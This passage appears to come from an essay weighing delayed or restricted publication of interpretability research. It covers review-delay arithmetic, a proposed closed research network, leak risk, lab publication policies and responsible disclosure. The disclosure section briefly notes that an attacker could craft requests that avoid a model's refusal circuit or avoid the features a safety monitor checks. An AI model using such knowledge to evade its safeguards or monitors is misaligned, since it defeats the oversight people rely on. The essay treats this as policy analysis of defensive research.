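Here p is the chance that publication would do more harm than good, L is the size of that net harm, and q is the chance that the team would discover the problem while waiting. Each of the m months of delay reduces the expected net benefit by c.

Suppose a result has an 80% chance of a net benefit of 20 researcher-months and a 20% chance of a net harm of 60. Publishing it immediately yields an average benefit of 4 researcher-months. A review with a one-in-four chance of catching the harmful case adds 0.2 × 0.25 × 60, or 3 researcher-months. If each month of delay loses half a researcher-month, a six-month delay cancels that gain. Five of those months are wasted if a one-month review would be just as likely to find the problem. If nobody reviews the draft during the delay, there is no chance of catching the harmful case, and the whole delay is a loss.

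The harm from each month of delay varies a lot between results. While a team waits, auditors do without the method, other groups may spend months duplicating it, and anyone who would have built on the result starts later. A finding about one model can soon be out of date, so a long delay may amount to never publishing it. People with a high λ also judge the harm to be greater, because they put more weight on each month that safety researchers lose.

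### Soares's closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposes a more permanent restriction than a delay. Members of a network across organisations would share results freely with each other and commit to not using them to push the capabilities frontier. They would keep the results inside the network until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use them wisely.

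The network is meant to keep most of the benefit of collaboration while keeping the results from engineers. Soares accepts that open sharing could in principle speed up AI and still improve humanity's chances, but he suspects that in practice it doesn't. He expects serious capability gains to come before enough progress on safety, so he thinks researchers will have to start keeping their results private at some point.

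In 2023 he thought that the field was not yet close to such insights, and that closing it would hinder the growth it needed. He also thought that people who want secrecy should start with the capabilities research that companies do openly. He left researchers to weigh the trade-off themselves.

A team may realise that an insight is dangerous only after finding it, and by then the team needs somewhere safe to discuss it. Bushnaq therefore wanted to establish confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied on honour alone. A commenter on Soares's post suggested central lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. Under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, another supporter of keeping research private was asked for case studies and for an explanation of how sharing in a "local cluster" would work across organisations. The supporter had no case studies, and mostly meant keeping work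 within a single research group.

Soares wants the community to be large, which adds to the risk of leaks. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a result in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% for a group of 50 and about 87% for a group of 200.

Members can also leak without meaning to. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a forum post about keeping secrets that others consider dangerous to spread, describes how this could happen. Someone hears a secret, and it half-consciously steers their research until they derive the same idea. They then believe they found it independently and feel free to share it. A promise of silence doesn't prevent this, because the person thinks they are keeping it.

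One commenter on Soares's post argued that the researchers most worried about alignment will be the ones who hold back results, so the fastest progress will come from teams that expect alignment to be solved automatically as AI becomes more capable. This is a reason to doubt that a small voluntary network would slow AI much, although it might still keep a few exceptional results from those teams.

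### What secrecy costs

The best argument against the network in that discussion was that secrecy would slow the improvement of tools. A commenter thought that people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they imagine one big insight solving interpretability. If the field needs good software instead, that software has to improve the way cars and guns did, through use and thousands of small changes. The commenter gave the example of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, which got better because thousands of people complained, corrected the documentation and rewrote parts of it. Ten successive improvements of 10% make a tool about 2.6 times as good, and a closed group would find fewer such improvements.

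The commenter accepted that this would probably help capabilities, but preferred a world in which AI is six months further ahead and everyone can easily look inside their models. Whether that is a good trade depends on λ. The claim about tools is convincing, though. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen could show that *AxBench* had tested the Gemma Scope autoencoders somewhat unfairly because the trained autoencoders were public. The argument is much weaker for publishing a general insight into transformers, which doesn't need thousands of users to find its bugs.

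Newcomers and academics would lose the most from private circulation. An academic who joined the 2023 discussion pointed out that colleagues would publish something either way, so if they didn't do open interpretability work, they would often do more capabilities work instead. The same person expected these colleagues to favour results useful for both safety and capabilities, which weakens the argument a little. A supporter of secrecy suggested recruiting through invitation-only workshops instead. This could bring in some good people, but only those the organisers already know about.

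Withholding a result can shift the balance of usefulness towards engineering if the discoverer works at an AI company, because the company's own engineers may see it while outside auditors don't. Suppose that 20 of the 300 safety researchers in the invented example, and 1,000 of the 10,000 engineers, work at that company. Suppose also that its engineers are five times as likely as others to apply the method, because the inventors sit nearby and can help. If only the company's staff see the result, safety gains 1.6 researcher-months and engineering gains 6. The ratio of gains moves from 2 to 1 in favour of safety under full publication to almost 4 to 1 in favour of engineering.

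A company could avoid this by keeping the result within its safety team, but people disagree about how independent such teams are. In the 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt pressure to excite colleagues who cared about capabilities. Another thought the researchers probably had nearly full autonomy in choosing their work. Neither had direct evidence. Giving outsiders better access might reduce the imbalance. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires evaluators who work inside a company with employee-level access. Such evaluators might be able to use unpublished methods, but academics and independent auditors would still lack them.

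### What laboratories and research groups do

There is very little public documentation of laboratories withholding interpretability results because they might help engineers. It may happen more often than the record suggests, since a team that withholds a result has no reason to announce it.

The clearest recent policy is in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo practises differential publishing, starts every new project at its strictest level of privacy, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to relax it. It also redacts sensitive information from its publications. An earlier and fuller version, which Hobbhahn helped to draft, has three levels:

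- Secret projects are open only to selected individuals.
- Private projects are open to all employees and some outsiders.
- Public projects are open to anyone.

One risk it names is a fundamental insight that speeds up AI without a proportional gain in safety. By default, the organisation's director, then Hobbhahn, sets the level after consulting the people who proposed the project. Conjecture, another alignment company, uses the same three labels in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* for much the same reason.

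In 2023 Olah wrote that Anthropic considered no research area automatically safe to publish. He said the company weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and had a formal review for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regarded as safe, so outsiders can't check how it makes these decisions.

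Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gives a more recent but less direct account. Carlini, a security researcher leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, had concluded from long conversations at Anthropic that it publishes safety research but not its work on training better models and designing products. A rule based on subject is simple to follow, but it would have allowed the induction-head paper to be published. Carlini was describing security research and admitted receiving some special assurances, so Anthropic may treat interpretability results differently.

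Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules for commercial reasons. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that certain papers are embargoed for six months and that several people must approve publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Carlini also found that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. None of these accounts singles out interpretability, and DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders only a few days before the Financial Times report.

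Companies that keep research secret for commercial reasons can also withhold results that matter for safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety researchers would want to see both kinds of work, and neither would obviously help anyone build a stronger model.

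Individual papers from 2026 vary widely in how they treat the risks of release. Six examples can't represent the field, but they show the range:

- *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers a conference's question about social impact with "N/A", on the grounds that the work has no broader impact.
- *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the same answer about safeguards, because it releases only research code.
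- *MURANO* (2026), which presents a tool for running interpretability experiments, warns that people could use it to weaken a model's safeguards and leaves responsible disclosure to its users.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) argues that its method doesn't improve generative capabilities, and that attackers already have simpler ways to modify open models.
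- *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports aggregate findings and withholds harmful prompts and any method for deployment.
- *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which presents a tool for checking how robustly models refuse dangerous biology questions, puts its most sensitive content behind a signed declaration.

The six statements are almost entirely about misuse. Only half a sentence, in the statement about prompt-specific circuits, is about whether the work could make models more capable.

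### Responsible disclosure

Barez and colleagues also concentrate on misuse. An attacker who knows which circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests could write requests that don't activate it, and one who knows which features a monitor checks could avoid activating them. They recommend responsible disclosure, which means telling a developer about a flaw and helping to fix it before publishing the details. They also want researchers to weigh the potential harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when the harm warrants it.

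But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets independent researchers replicate findings and discover hidden failures. They think dual use is a reason to deploy and evaluate the research carefully.

Telling the developer before publishing is a good policy for flaws in a particular model. If researchers find a way to switch off a model's refusals, they can report it, wait for a fix and then publish, which delays safety work only briefly. *BioRefusalAudit* recommends the same course for any new mechanism of this kind that its users discover. The policy works less well for models that people have already downloaded.

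Responsible disclosure is much less useful for limiting capability gains. If an explanation helps engineers design a better architecture, there is no flaw for a developer to fix, and telling the developer first would give the result to the engineers most able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that AI research is like computer security, where publication often favours defence. The historical pattern that Barez and colleagues describe doesn't settle the matter either, since attack and defence can both grow stronger while one gains much more.

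The argument for independent scrutiny still applies to capability gains and is a good reason to publish ordinary results in full. For the rare general insight that engineers could quickly build into new models, a short review by a few trusted people from different organisations seems better than immediate publication or indefinite secrecy. The team should set an end date for the review in advance, so that it has to justify any further delay.
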